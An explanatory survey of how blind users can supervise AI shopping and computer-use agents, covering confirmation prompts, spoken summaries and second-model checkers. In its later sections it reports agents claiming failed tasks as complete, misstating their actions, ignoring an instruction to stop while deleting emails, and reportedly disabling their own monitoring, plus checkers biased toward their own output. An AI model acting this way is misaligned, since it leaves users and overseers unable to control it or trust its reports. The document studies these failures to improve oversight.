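Most evidence on fatigue comes from prompts that people can answer "yes" to without thinking. Morae asks users to choose between options, such as lemon, lime or peach, so "yes" isn't enough. A tired user could still take the first option every time, but would at least hear that there were others. The approval figures therefore probably overstate how quickly people would stop thinking about real choices.

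### When each prompt must be heard

A 40-word confirmation takes 8 seconds to hear at 300 words a minute and 16 seconds at 150. When Yan's participants approved every action, they spent about 8 seconds in total on each prompt. Listening to 18 40-word prompts at 300 words a minute would take 2.4 minutes, not counting time to think.

Sighted people can skim a familiar prompt for the amount or the recipient, but a listener hears the words in order and may cut the speech off early. If every request begins "The assistant would like your permission to", someone who stops listening after five words won't know what the request is for. It would be better to start with the details that vary, such as "$34.90 to the shop for one pan." The prompt should also state what the action will do, since 31 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* involved prompts that showed a command and left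 the user to work out its effect.

People might tire of prompts sooner when they have to listen to them, or the effort of listening might make them more attentive. The experiments above don't settle this because they used on-screen prompts.

A listener also depends more on the agent's wording. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's warning that attackers may try to wear people down with prompts or present a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action. A blind user who can't easily inspect the page behind the summary would be more vulnerable.

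Slower checks also affect how many stops are worthwhile. Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise simulated agents and correct their mistakes. People finished 13.54% faster when the agent asked for confirmation during the task than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred being asked during the task. The researchers used a model to choose when the agent should ask, comparing the time a check takes with the time it saves in finding the faulty step and redoing the work that followed.

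A simplified version shows what happens when checking takes longer. Suppose an agent gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, takes 5 seconds per step, and could stop for a check after step 5. There is a 23% chance of an error in the first five steps, in which case the check saves the 25 seconds of redoing the last five. There is about a 17% chance that the first error comes later, in which case the check saves the user from inspecting the first five steps again.

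| | Time to inspect one step | Average saving from the extra check | Time the check takes | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted user | 2 s | 7.4 s | 5 s | Yes |
| Blind user | 8 s | 12.7 s | 20 s | No |

The user times are invented, but they show a problem with counting only time. The calculation gives the blind user fewer stops, even though that user is less likely to notice the error any other way. It also assumes that anyone who checks will recognize a mistake. A fairer calculation would include the loss from errors that nobody catches.

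Zhou and colleagues limit their model to tasks with a clear difference between right and wrong. In their preliminary study, an agent chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, and participants had trouble saying whether that was an error. Checkpoints like these can catch a wrong click, but to choose between hotels, the agent needs to ask users what they prefer.

### Who decides how often the agent stops

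Blind users disagree about how often an agent should pause. In the interviews after the OLLA study, participants wanted the agent to ask before important actions. One of Morae's testers was "comfortable allowing the agent to proceed independently", but thought that others might want more frequent pauses because monitoring is harder for them. She suggested letting each user choose. One participant in Zhou and colleagues' preliminary study would rather do a task by hand than check each of the agent's steps.

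Frequent stops can also be patronizing, particularly if a product imposes more of them on blind people than on everyone else. A blind accountant who books the same train every week doesn't need to confirm the station each time.

Letting users decide allows for these differences, but it doesn't guarantee good protection. Yan's participants who set their own rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which put off the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. By contrast, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission prompts switched off.

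A reasonable compromise is for developers to make the agent stop before actions that are costly or hard to undo, and for users to decide how often it asks about their preferences. Peng and colleagues propose something similar for a future version of Morae. Each step would get a score for how uncertain the situation is and how much the user wants to be involved. The agent would pause when the score passed a threshold, which would be lower for a payment than for scrolling. They haven't yet built or tested this.

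*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends grading by stakes too, with a log and a later check for low-risk navigation and a preview or approval for high-impact actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user can recover from the action. For everyday tasks, the grades might look like this:

| Action | If it goes wrong | Suitable stop |
|---|---|---|
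| Searching or sorting | The agent can go back | None, but keep a log |
| Adding a pan to the cart | The user can remove it | A question if several pans fit |
| Ordering the pan | The shop may cancel it within the hour | One confirmation with the item, seller, total and address |
| Buying a nonrefundable ticket or sending a message | The user often can't undo it | A confirmation, with the original page or full draft available |

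A user can reverse an order only if they notice the mistake in time, so developers should base the grade on when a blind user is likely to notice it.

Unnecessary prompts take up the user's time and can also make necessary prompts less useful, as the earlier rule, q × d × L > c, shows. Suppose a prompt takes 15 seconds, worth about 8 cents at $20 an hour, and the action is wrong 2% of the time. If the user catches 17% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did early on, the prompt is worth showing when more than about $25 is at stake. If fatigue from unnecessary prompts lowers that rate to 5%, the threshold rises to about $83.

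The software has to enforce stopping points, whoever sets them. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and ignored her instruction to stop. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then tried another approach, and the user couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. After a refusal, an agent should at least state what it will do instead.

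### Guiding the user instead of acting

An assistant can also leave every action to the user. *From Struggle to Success* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents AskEase, an add-on for the NVDA screen reader that gives instructions one keyboard step at a time. AskEase uses a screenshot, the current focus, and a record of recent key presses and speech to work out where the user is. A user who gets stuck can press a shortcut for revised instructions.

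Twelve blind people tried AskEase on unfamiliar tasks in Word or Excel. With it, they completed an average of 1.5 out of 2 tasks within 20 minutes, compared with 0.5 using their usual tools, mostly chat assistants and search engines. They also reported less effort and frustration with AskEase.

This way of working avoids much of the checking problem because the user presses each key, knows what should happen next and hears the result. Nothing gets bought or sent until the user does it. But the instructions can be wrong. AskEase gave one participant a formula that referred to the wrong cell.

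Guidance is also slow. The six participants who finished both tasks needed between 14 and 20 minutes. One participant, a developer, finished both Excel tasks in under 8 minutes with a coding agent, his usual tool, but completed only one in 20 minutes with AskEase. The coding agent had emptied the Excel file, and he could continue only after manually making a copy of the file. Chen and colleagues take this as a reason for people to learn the steps, so that they can intervene when automation fails. It also shows that an experienced user may recover from a serious agent error and still save time.

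The study doesn't compare guidance with GUI agents. AskEase can't help with controls that don't work from the keyboard. In a separate test, the researchers completed 43 of 45 tasks using its guidance with the display off. One of the two failures was drawing a circle in Paint, which required dragging the mouse. Guidance will often fail in the same way on badly built websites, where blind people have the most reason to use an agent.

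An agent can combine the two approaches on sites that work with a screen reader. It could find the pan and fill in the checkout form, then guide the user through the order summary and let them press the final button. This would add a minute or two to the purchase, and it requires a browser that the user's screen reader can read.

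## Studies of spoken options, progress reports and summaries

Before answering an agent's question, a sighted user can look back at the list of products and the total, but spoken words are gone once the listener has heard them. If the agent talks in its own voice while the screen reader is reading the page, the user hears two voices at once and may miss what both are saying.

Braille avoids some of these problems because it is silent and lets a reader stay on an order number for as long as they like. A text log of the agent's messages also helps people who use speech, because they can go back and hear a line again, provided they can reach the log. Leporini, Buzzi and Della Penna, in *A Preliminary Evaluation of Generative AI Tools for Blind Users*, examined ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity with screen readers and found problems with navigation and with the clarity of feedback. Kodandaram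 and colleagues built OLLA partly because existing agents often gave screen reader users little access to a log of the agents' steps.

### Three products at a time

In *Toward Independent Online Shopping of the Visually Impaired Through Voice-based Computer-Using Agent*, Shin, Oh and colleagues (2026) had 12 Korean adults shop on the Naver Shopping website by talking to OpenAI's Operator. All were totally blind or had very little sight, and none had been born that way. In this Wizard-of-Oz study, a person working behind the scenes typed participants' spoken words into Operator to avoid speech recognition errors. Each participant shopped for 50 minutes and then gave an hour-long interview.

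Participants could handle about three products at once, fewer than the five that earlier research on voice interfaces had suggested. They wanted the name, price and rating first and other details only if they asked. At about 15 words per product, three products take 9 seconds to hear at 300 words a minute and 18 seconds at 150. Five products take 15 seconds at the faster speed and 30 at the slower one. Listeners also have to remember the first product until the last one ends.

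A short list leaves out most of what the shop sells, so how the agent picks the three options matters. All 12 participants asked for recommendations ranked by popularity and for summaries of reviews. That is a sensible way to shop without seeing the photographs, but the fourth most popular pan may be cheaper or a better fit. An agent could begin with "Three of 24 ten-inch pans, most popular first," so that the user knows there are others and can ask for a different order.

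Participants also struggled to come up with open-ended questions. They liked the agent to tell them their options, such as the available styles of jeans. Listing options partly answers the objection that a blind user has to think of the right question before conversation can help, though the agent still decides which options to mention.

Participants' questions included what was in fashion, which colors went together, and the exact shade of a garment, such as "melange gray". They worried that the agent might invent or misread these details, which they had no other way to check. People who have been blind from birth may care about different things, but the study included none.

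### Checks phrased as statements

Because speech left them nothing to look back at, participants repeatedly asked to double-check a product before it went into the cart. Shin and colleagues advise designers to phrase such checks as statements rather than questions. One likely advantage is that a statement has to contain the facts. A user who has lost track of what "this" is may still say yes to "Shall I add this to the cart?" If they hear "Adding the black jeans, size 32, 39,000 won" instead, they can object if a detail is wrong and don't have to reply if everything is right.

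An agent's announcement works as a check only if the user has time to stop the action. If the agent announces a pair of jeans and adds them to the cart in the same second, the user learns of the action too late to stop it. Silence is also poor evidence of consent, since the user may not have been listening. This hardly matters for a cart, because the user can remove the item. Before a payment, the agent should state the details and wait for an explicit answer.

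Peng and colleagues suggest a similar combination for checking results, with the result first and then a choice, as in "Page numbers added—accept or undo?" They also suggest links that take the user straight to the change.

The study by Shin and colleagues ended before payment. Participants said they were uneasy about leaving decisions at that stage to an agent, but the study doesn't show how carefully they would have listened with their own money at stake. The limit of three reflects what 12 people preferred and could manage in one setting. The researchers didn't test lists of different lengths or count the mistakes people made with each. Because a person did the transcribing, the study also can't show how often a real voice agent would mishear "size 13" as "size 30", an error users would have to check for.

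### Sounds while the agent works

Short sounds can report progress without taking up the speech channel. Morae, the browser agent that pauses for choices, makes a clicking sound when it selects a button or link and a typing sound when it fills in a field. One tone means it needs an answer, and another confirms that an action has succeeded. The ten people who compared Morae with Operator and TaxyAI rated how aware they felt of each agent's actions and the results.

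| Average rating out of 7 | Morae | Operator | TaxyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the agent's actions | 6.2 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| Awareness of the results | 6.4 | 4.6 | 2.6 |

One participant said that Morae's sounds made it clear when a change to a calendar event had worked. With Operator, the same person "often felt uncertain" about whether requested changes had taken effect.

The difference between Morae's and Operator's ratings is so large compared with their spread that hardly anyone can have rated Operator as high as the lowest rating for Morae. It is less clear how much of the difference comes from the sounds, because Operator streamed its remote browser as images, which participants' screen readers couldn't read. Morae also asked questions and offered forms that listed the site's defaults, and either would make people feel better informed.

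Remote browsers don't fully explain the scores, because TaxyAI ran in the user's own Chrome, as Morae did, and still scored lowest. Being able to read the page with a screen reader apparently wasn't enough to make people feel they knew what had happened, though they may not have checked the page.

These ratings measure how informed people felt. Even with Morae, an average of 3.5 of the nine tasks went wrong or stayed unfinished, and Peng and colleagues don't report whether people recognized those failures. A stricter test would be to ask each participant what was now in the cart or calendar and compare the answer with the page.

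A click sound also indicates only that the agent pressed something, and it is the same for "Add to cart" and "Add protection plan." The sound that confirms success is only as reliable as the test that triggers it. If the agent plays it whenever the model classifies a step as successful, the user will hear the same sound when that classification is wrong.

Sounds are better suited to showing that the agent is still running. With a quiet tone every few seconds, the man who used Comet would not have had to guess during its silent delays. Speech can then be kept for events that matter to the user, such as a new page, a changed price or an error message. Under web accessibility guidelines, developers should already make such status messages available to screen readers without moving the keyboard focus. One of Morae's testers wanted to customize the sounds, and another suggested vibration, which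 would help people who are deafblind or in a noisy place.

### Conversation instead of a screen reader

An agent can also read a page for the user, who explores it by talking. *Conversational AI for Digital Accessibility* (Esposito, Lanzilotti and colleagues, 2026, *International Journal of Human-Computer Interaction*) compared this way of browsing with screen readers in an experiment with 30 BLV participants. According to an article in the newsletter A11y explained, *AI agents promise digital independence, but what does the research actually show?* (2026), participants had more success with their tasks and a better experience with the conversational system.

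The same research group appears to have set out this design in 2024. In *Participatory Design for Creating Conversational Agents to Improve Web Accessibility*, Costabile, Lanzilotti and colleagues describe a test of ConWeb, a prototype that reads a page's code, arranges its content as a tree and lets the user move through it by voice. Each participant does four tasks on the website of the Italian city of Bari, with ConWeb and with a screen reader, in random order. The tasks are to find out how to book an online appointment, which services people visit most, how to request an electronic identity card and how to pay the waste tax.

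In an earlier trial with four people, users liked hearing long text in short segments and being able to pause and return to an earlier segment. This makes speech a little easier to review, and agents could present an order in the same way.

Finding the right page about a tax differs from checking that an agent has paid it. None of the four tasks has an effect that the user might need to undo, and people who read the wrong page usually find out soon enough. The result suggests that a blind person could get through an unfamiliar page more easily by conversation, which would make checking less work, but it doesn't show that they would catch more errors. ConWeb also starts from the page's own code, so its users are exposed to fewer misreadings than people who depend on an agent's interpretation of a screenshot.

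### Following the agent step by step

A blind person might be able to follow an agent and take over at any point if it worked as a screen reader user does, from the keyboard and one element at a time. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues tested how well an agent could work this way. They had already recorded 40.4 hours of sighted people and blind and low-vision people doing 60 tasks, to compare the two groups. They then gave the same tasks to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, first with a mouse and keyboard, then with the keyboard alone, and finally with the screen magnified to 150%.

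| | Mouse and keyboard | Keyboard only | Magnified screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 78.3% | 41.7% | 28.3% |
| Average time per task | 325 s | 651 s | 1,072 s |
| Average mouse and keyboard actions | 105 | 211 | 306 |

The restricted agents did much worse even though they were allowed 100 steps instead of 50. The figure for magnification is doubtful because the paper also says that the magnified agent completed only one web task and one task involving several programs, which would be 2 out of 60, or about 3%. On either figure, the agent usually failed. It often lost track of controls just outside the enlarged part of the screen, a familiar problem for people who use magnifiers.

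The keyboard test is weaker evidence about screen readers than its label, "SR-CUA", suggests. The NVDA screen reader was running, but the agent couldn't use its speech or the accessibility tree. It worked from screenshots of the whole screen and pressed keys. When a dialog opened, the agent often kept typing into the wrong window. A screen reader user would have heard the focus move. An agent that received NVDA's output might do far better, and so might a newer model.

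Listening to a keyboard agent as it works might not be worthwhile even if the agent succeeded more often. This one performed an action about every three seconds, slow enough for a listener to keep up, but it took almost 11 minutes per task on average, compared with three and a half minutes for BLV participants doing the tasks themselves. It also did tasks in ways that few people would. To compress a folder, it typed a long text command, whereas BLV participants went to the folder and explored the options there. After a mistake, participants fixed the last step, but the agent often started over, so a listener would have had trouble telling whether it was making progress or repeating itself.

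It seems better to let the agent work in whatever way is most reliable and to make its stopping points easy to inspect. The BLV participants' own habits show what users should be able to check there. Before acting, they checked which window or pane was active, and afterward they listened for an explicit message such as "Saved", "Submitted" or "Added to cart". In all three conditions, the agents often failed at this last stage, completing every other step but stopping without pressing Save, Apply or Done.

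An agent could therefore name the active window, repeat the page's confirmation message word for word, and leave the keyboard focus on that message. If no message appeared, it should say so. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues also want tests to check that an agent leaves the user's screen reader mode and zoom level as it found them. Their participants asked for agents that take over parts of a task when invited, explain what they are doing in language that suits a screen reader, and make the result easy to undo.

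All of this depends on pages that a screen reader can read, and fixing accessibility problems may also help agents. A11y explained describes a test by AudioEye in which agents made 1,560 attempts on six websites. On the site with the most accessibility problems, agents completed 31% of tasks before the problems were fixed and 96% afterward. The other sites may have gained much less, and AudioEye has an interest in the result because it sells accessibility services.

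### One grocery order, summarized twice

A spoken summary is the agent's account, heard or read in braille, of what it did and what resulted. Suppose a blind user asks for oat milk, two loaves of wholewheat bread, a dozen large eggs, six bananas and a bag of Hillside coffee, to arrive tomorrow evening. (The shop and the order are invented.) The agent might finish with this:

> All done! Your groceries will arrive tomorrow evening at your usual address. I made one small swap because something was out of stock.

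Suppose a spoken summary says only that a shopping order is "all done", that it is going to the "usual address" and that the agent made a "small" swap. The summary takes about five seconds to hear at 300 words a minute, but it is almost useless for checking the order. The agent may have filled the cart without paying, and the "usual address" may be one the user has moved away from. The user doesn't learn the price or what the agent swapped, and may not think to ask about a swap described as "small".

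A better summary of the same order would be:

1. Order placed, with one replacement. Shop's message: "Thanks, we've got your order." Order number 48172.
2. Five products. Oat milk, one carton. Wholewheat bread, two loaves. Large eggs, twelve. Bananas, six. Hillside decaf coffee, one bag.
3. Total $33.09, including $3.99 delivery and a $2 tip.
4. Going to 14 Alder Street, Apartment 3, tomorrow, 5 to 7 p.m.
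5. Replacement: you asked for Hillside regular coffee, $8.50. It was out of stock, so I chose the decaf, $9.
6. You didn't specify these. Oat milk: I took one of three at $4.50. Tip: $2. Further replacements: allowed.
7. To cancel or change, open Your Orders before 10 tonight and press Cancel Order.

This has just over 100 words and takes at least 21 seconds at 300 words a minute, or 43 at 150. The status comes first because many people will stop it early, and because the rest would hardly matter if the order hadn't gone through. The opening sentence also mentions the replacement, so someone who stops after five words knows there is one.

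The items, total and address come next because the user can compare them with what they asked for and expected to pay. The replacement and the defaults need more explanation because the user couldn't have predicted them. A switch to decaf matters a lot to some coffee drinkers, even though the shop's software treats it as a small change. The sixth line covers what the user left open, including the tie between three oat milks, which the order itself doesn't show.

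The instructions for undoing the order come last because the user needs them only if something above was wrong. But a short deadline should go in the first line, for example if the shop allowed only five minutes for changes.

Each line begins with a word or two that identifies it, so a user reading the log can skip to the address. On a braille display, "Total $33.09" appears at the start of the line. For a regular order, a user might want to hear only the first line and any changes from last week.

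### Words copied from the page

The agent's software should copy the names, amounts, address and order number directly from the shop's page instead of having the model rewrite them. A model that rewords "Hillside Decaf" as "Hillside coffee" drops the word the user needed. Dates are risky too, as with the app that misread 10/01.

Copied text also makes the rest of the check faster. A user who hears "48172" can use a Find command to search for that number on the order page or in the shop's email. A phrase such as "about thirty dollars" gives them no exact text to search for, and it could describe a total of $28 or $33.

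Shops often give a bag of coffee a name like "Hillside Ground Coffee Medium Roast 100% Arabica Decaffeinated 12 oz Bag", and five names that long in a spoken summary would make the total easy to miss. The agent can leave words out of the spoken name as long as it doesn't replace any, but it must keep the full name in the log in case it drops the wrong word. If it read a price from an image, it should say so, because the user may not be able to find the same text with a screen reader.

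The summary should also describe what is on the page after the task, rather than repeat the request. When OLLA's users asked for a 15-by-15 table in Word, agents sometimes stopped at the largest size in the visible grid. A summary that gave the number of rows and columns read back from the document would have exposed this error, which "I inserted your 15-by-15 table" would have hidden.

### What even a good summary leaves open

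A detailed summary can be wrong in every line if the agent misread the page or wrote the summary from its plan, and the user will hear a wrong address in the same voice as a right one. The detail may also make a wrong summary more convincing, because blind users in earlier interviews found detailed image descriptions more trustworthy than short ones. But users can check details against other evidence. For example, they can compare the total in a summary with the $43.09 in the shop's email, which they can't do if the summary only says "all done".

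The field study by Peng and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much such summaries could help. Of the 295 reports that were wrong by the strict count, 182 (62%) involved ambiguous requests. An agent that accurately listed its defaults and the options it had passed over could have alerted users to all of these. The other 113 were plain failures, and a longer report from the same agent would probably have repeated the mistake. One of Morae's testers wanted the agent to say how confident it was in the options it suggested, but that would also rely on the agent's own account.

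An agent can't report changes it didn't detect, such as a membership that the site added at checkout. A separate tool that describes changes on the page might catch some of them. Kanchi and colleagues built Coral to give screen reader users short summaries of changes, and had eight blind and low-vision people try it on web pages that update during use. The study focused mainly on how people experienced the tool and secondarily on task performance, and the participants were browsing for themselves rather than checking an agent's work.

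Some details of the grocery order aren't settled when the agent gives its summary. The site had ticked the box that allows further replacements, so a worker at the shop may swap the eggs the next morning, which may change the bill. The agent can warn the user about the box and offer to untick it, but the delivery may still differ from an accurate summary.

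## Tests of agents' own reports and of second AI checkers

A well-designed summary is of little use if the agent reports success after most of its failures. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) measured this in ParaGUI, a system that splits a computer task among several agents working in parallel. ParaGUI failed 125 tasks and reported success on 111 of them (89%). On the other 14, it reported failure or ran out of its budget.

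The 89% isn't the chance that a given "done" is false, because it leaves out the tasks that ParaGUI completed. Suppose an agent succeeds in a share p of its tasks and always reports those successes, but also reports a share s of its failures as successes. The chance that a reported success is real is then

p / (p + (1 − p) × s)

The table uses p = 86%, Claude Fable 5's score on the desktop benchmark OSWorld.

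| Share of failures reported as successes (s) | Chance that "done" is true |
|---|---|
| 89%, as with ParaGUI | 87.3% |
| 55%, as in Peng and colleagues' field study | 91.8% |
| 10% | 98.4% |

A user who knew the agent's success rate would already be 86% sure that it had completed the task before hearing its report. At the rate ParaGUI reports its failures, hearing "done" raises that figure by only about one percentage point. An agent that reported nine out of ten of its failures would be far more useful to a blind user, even if it completed no more tasks.

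*VLAA-GUI* (2026) presents an agent with a built-in planner meant to prevent premature "done" signals. Running on Claude Opus 4.6, the agent scored 77.5% on the OSWorld benchmark, but its most common failure was still reporting unfinished tasks as complete.

Agents can also finish a task without reporting it. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested embodied agents, which move and act in a space instead of operating software. The model InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 episodes but failed to report this in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving around. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this mistake in only four episodes. The same mistake on a shopping site could lead a user to order a second frying pan.

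### Misread screens and misleading reports

An agent's report may be wrong because the agent misread the last page, or because it didn't look and assumed that the earlier steps had worked. The report may also contradict the agent's own record. Benchmarks rarely separate these cases, because they compare the report with the result, which doesn't show why the agent reported what it did.

The ParaGUI analysis attributes 53% of the 111 false reports mainly to one agent's mistakes in operating the interface, and 30% to errors in dividing up the task or combining the results. In one case, an agent recovered from misreading the screen, but the file it finally saved was still wrong. These causes explain why the tasks failed, and they suggest that the system often didn't notice. They don't show that it knew about the failures and hid them.

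Coding agents often infer too much from a step that succeeded. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it examined, 235 in all, overstated success. One agent, asked to replace a text box with a drop-down list, changed one component and reported that all changes were in place after the program built without errors. But the page used separate controls for adding and editing entries, and those were still text boxes. A shopping agent could make the same kind of mistake by concluding that an order had gone through because the site accepted the card number.

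An agent can also describe a result accurately but misunderstand its cause. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on work done at Epoch AI, a research group. In a pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing.

In 10.3% of the user-reported failures collected in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), the agent misstated its own actions. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after saying it had changed them all. These are only the cases that users noticed, so they don't show how common such misstatements are. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent had falsely denied what it had done, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

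Even a plainly false report doesn't prove that the agent meant to mislead. Some of the embodied agents reported success after making no progress. *Done, But Not Sure* suggests that they may have misjudged the situation or used the success report as a default way to end the task, but the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

Which check will help a blind user depends on the kind of error the agent made. Its log may be enough to expose a claim about a step the agent never took. If the agent misread the screen, the log will contain the same misreading, so a person or another program has to look at the page again.

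### How a second checker works

The usual remedy is to have another AI model, which researchers call a judge, check the agent's work. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for such checkers, defines the record of a run as the user's request, a screenshot of each state, and the agent's reasoning and action at each step. The checker reads some or all of this record, compares the outcome with the request, and returns a verdict. *Are We Done Yet?* (2025) argues that a checker is needed most when the record contains no simple sign of success.

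The checker in *MyPCBench* (2026) examines the record more closely than some others. It runs once for each criterion, an average of 6.5 times per task, and receives every action and screenshot each time. For the frying pan, the criteria might be the size, the quantity, the seller, the address and a confirmation from the shop. Separate verdicts would work well in speech, because the user would hear which detail was wrong instead of just "failed".

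*WeaveBench* (2026) uses an agent as its checker, which opens the finished files, looks at images one at a time and returns to suspicious parts of the record. In the OLLA field study, one agent never pressed Save when exporting a Word file as a PDF. A checker that tried to open the PDF would have discovered this. Qian cites research from 2024 in which agent-style checkers agreed with human experts about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for a simple prompt.

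Morae also lets users ask a second model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, for a visual check after a task. Peng and colleagues' technical test measured how well Morae chose its pauses, but not how often Gemini's checks were right. They report 96% accuracy for a different part of Morae, which distinguishes questions about the interface from commands.

### How often checkers are right

Researchers usually describe a checker by its precision, the share of the runs it accepts that really succeeded, and its recall, the share of real successes that it accepts. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù et al., 2025) was an early attempt to measure both for web agents by comparing checkers with human labels. Newer checkers have improved. *SeekJudge* (2026) reports a recall of 80% for its own model and 72% for an earlier checker when both wrongly accepted the same share of failed runs. In a comparison with another checker,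 its model's recall was 70% and the other's was 54%.

The human labels also contain errors. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-examined 30 AgentRewardBench runs that had been labeled as successes and judged that eight had failed. In one, the agent had to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a mobile screenshot. A checker that correctly rejected this run would have been marked wrong.

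Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, labelled runs more carefully. Three people judged each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The final set has 1,019 runs from the web, phones, Windows and Ubuntu, of which 440 succeeded and 579 failed. The researchers then tested 27 models as checkers, giving each the last five screenshots, along with the agent's reasoning and actions.

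The precision figures in the table are calculated from the published rates. The last column covers a harder subset of 284 runs, mostly ones the human labelers had disagreed on.

| Checker | Successes accepted (recall) | Failures caught | Precision | Hard failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 86% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 87.8% | 85% | 67.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% | 83% | 64.6% |
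| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.5% | 74.0% | 74% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 70% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 59% | 1.5% |

A checker with high recall can still miss most failures. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted nearly every successful run, but it also accepted most of the failed runs and almost all of the hard failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a later model than the one in Morae, missed about a quarter of the failures. All of these models date from mid-2026 or earlier, and the newest ones may do better.

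Precision also depends on how often the agent fails, and more than half the runs here were failures. If Claude Opus 4.8 had the same error rates when checking an agent whose reported successes were wrong 23% of the time, about 3.5% of the tasks it accepted would still be wrong. If the agent's reported successes were wrong only 2% of the time, about 0.2% of accepted tasks would be wrong, but five out of six tasks the checker flagged as failures would actually be successes.

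### What a check is worth to a buyer

False alarms take up a blind user's time, but a checker can still be worthwhile. Checking all 1,019 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $100, or ten cents a run. Sun and colleagues consider this too expensive for training, which can take tens of thousands of verdicts, but a person buying a frying pan needs only one verdict.

A user could make the three-minute check from the earlier example, which costs $1 and finds 60% of errors, only when the AI checker raises an alarm. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time, the checker raises an alarm on 10.5% of tasks. The average cost is then about 20 cents per task, and the two checks together catch 53% of errors. By the rule q × d × L > c, checking only after alarms is worthwhile when an unnoticed error would cost more than about $19, while checking every task by hand is worthwhile only when it would cost more than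 about $83.

That is probably too optimistic, because some of the failed runs in the test presumably ended without any claim of success. Those should be easier to catch than the runs that look finished, which are the ones users need help with. With Claude Opus 4.8's results on the hard subset, the threshold would be about $49.

### Errors that checkers miss

The most common error for every model was accepting an incomplete task, which accounted for two thirds of all the checkers' errors. Overall, checkers wrongly accepted three runs for each one they wrongly rejected. The ratio was about two to one for the strongest checker.

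The agent's own account appears to be part of the reason. When Sun and colleagues removed the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, 22.7% of the checkers' verdicts changed and accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 percentage points. Changing which screenshots the checkers saw changed accuracy by less than half a point. The text is useful evidence, but a checker that relies on it heavily can also accept a false claim that the agent states confidently. On the hard subset, checkers had the most trouble with failures detectable only by reading the screen, which are the failures for which a blind user most needs a second check.

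Checkers are also poor at judging whether a successful run served the user's intentions. Human labelers gave each successful run one of two ratings for this. GPT-5.5 did best, with an average recall of 58.7% across the two ratings, compared with 50% for giving every run the same rating. Most checkers tended to give the higher rating, whichever one the labelers gave.

Even this test leaves out many of the problems found in the field studies, because the researchers removed ambiguous instructions beforehand. A checker might correctly confirm that the cheapest sparkling water is in the cart without mentioning the two other flavors at the same price.

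### Two checkers with the same blind spot

Blind people already pass results from one AI tool to another, and a product could do this automatically. A second checker adds less if it misses the same errors as the first.

Suppose an agent reports 100 tasks as done, 23 of them are wrong, and each of two checkers misses 30% of errors, about what the two best models missed in the hard subset. One checker alone would miss about seven of the 23. If the checkers' misses are independent, both would miss the same error 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), leaving about two wrong tasks undetected. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second checker adds nothing, and about seven remain undetected. If the second checker misses half of the errors the first one missed, 15% remain undetected, or three to four tasks.

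To get this benefit, the user has to treat a rejection by either checker as an alarm, which also produces more false alarms. If each checker wrongly rejects 9% of correctly completed tasks and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them will wrongly reject about 17%.

The evidence suggests that current models' errors partly overlap. If three checkers were each right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 97% of the time. In Sun and colleagues' test, a vote among the top three models was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best model alone.

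They also report an agreement score of about 0.71 (out of 1) between pairs of top checkers. Some of that agreement comes from both being right. If each checker is right 88% to 90% of the time, a score of 0.71 implies that both are wrong on roughly 3% to 5% of runs, compared with 1% to 1.5% if their errors were independent. So when one checker is wrong, the other is also wrong about 30% to 40% of the time.

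At least one model in the pool gave the right verdict on 99% of runs, but a user has no way of knowing which model to believe.

Models may also share preferences. Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own work, and they preferred their own output to better human work, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* This is a good reason not to let an agent grade itself. More capable models may not solve the problem. Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability didn't reduce this bias, according to *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026).

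Using a different company's model removes the most direct form of this bias but perhaps not all of it. In *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), language models chose between goods, including consumer products, and tended to prefer those that language models had described over those that people had described. An agent might therefore choose a pan partly because of its AI-written description, and a checker from another company might approve the choice for the same reason. This preference would matter much less when the checker only has to compare a price or an address.

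### Making a checker more useful

A blind user would benefit most from a checker that uses different evidence than the agent used. For a web purchase, it could reopen the order page and read both the accessibility tree and an image. The tree can show whether a box is ticked, and the image can show a label that the developers left out of the tree. The checker could also work without the agent's reasoning. In Sun and colleagues' test, removing the reasoning but keeping the list of actions lowered accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points.

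Using a different model is also sensible, but the evidence on shared errors suggests it will help only modestly if both models work from the same record. Sun and colleagues suggest that explicitly instructing a checker to verify completion may help more than adding checkers, though they haven't tested this.

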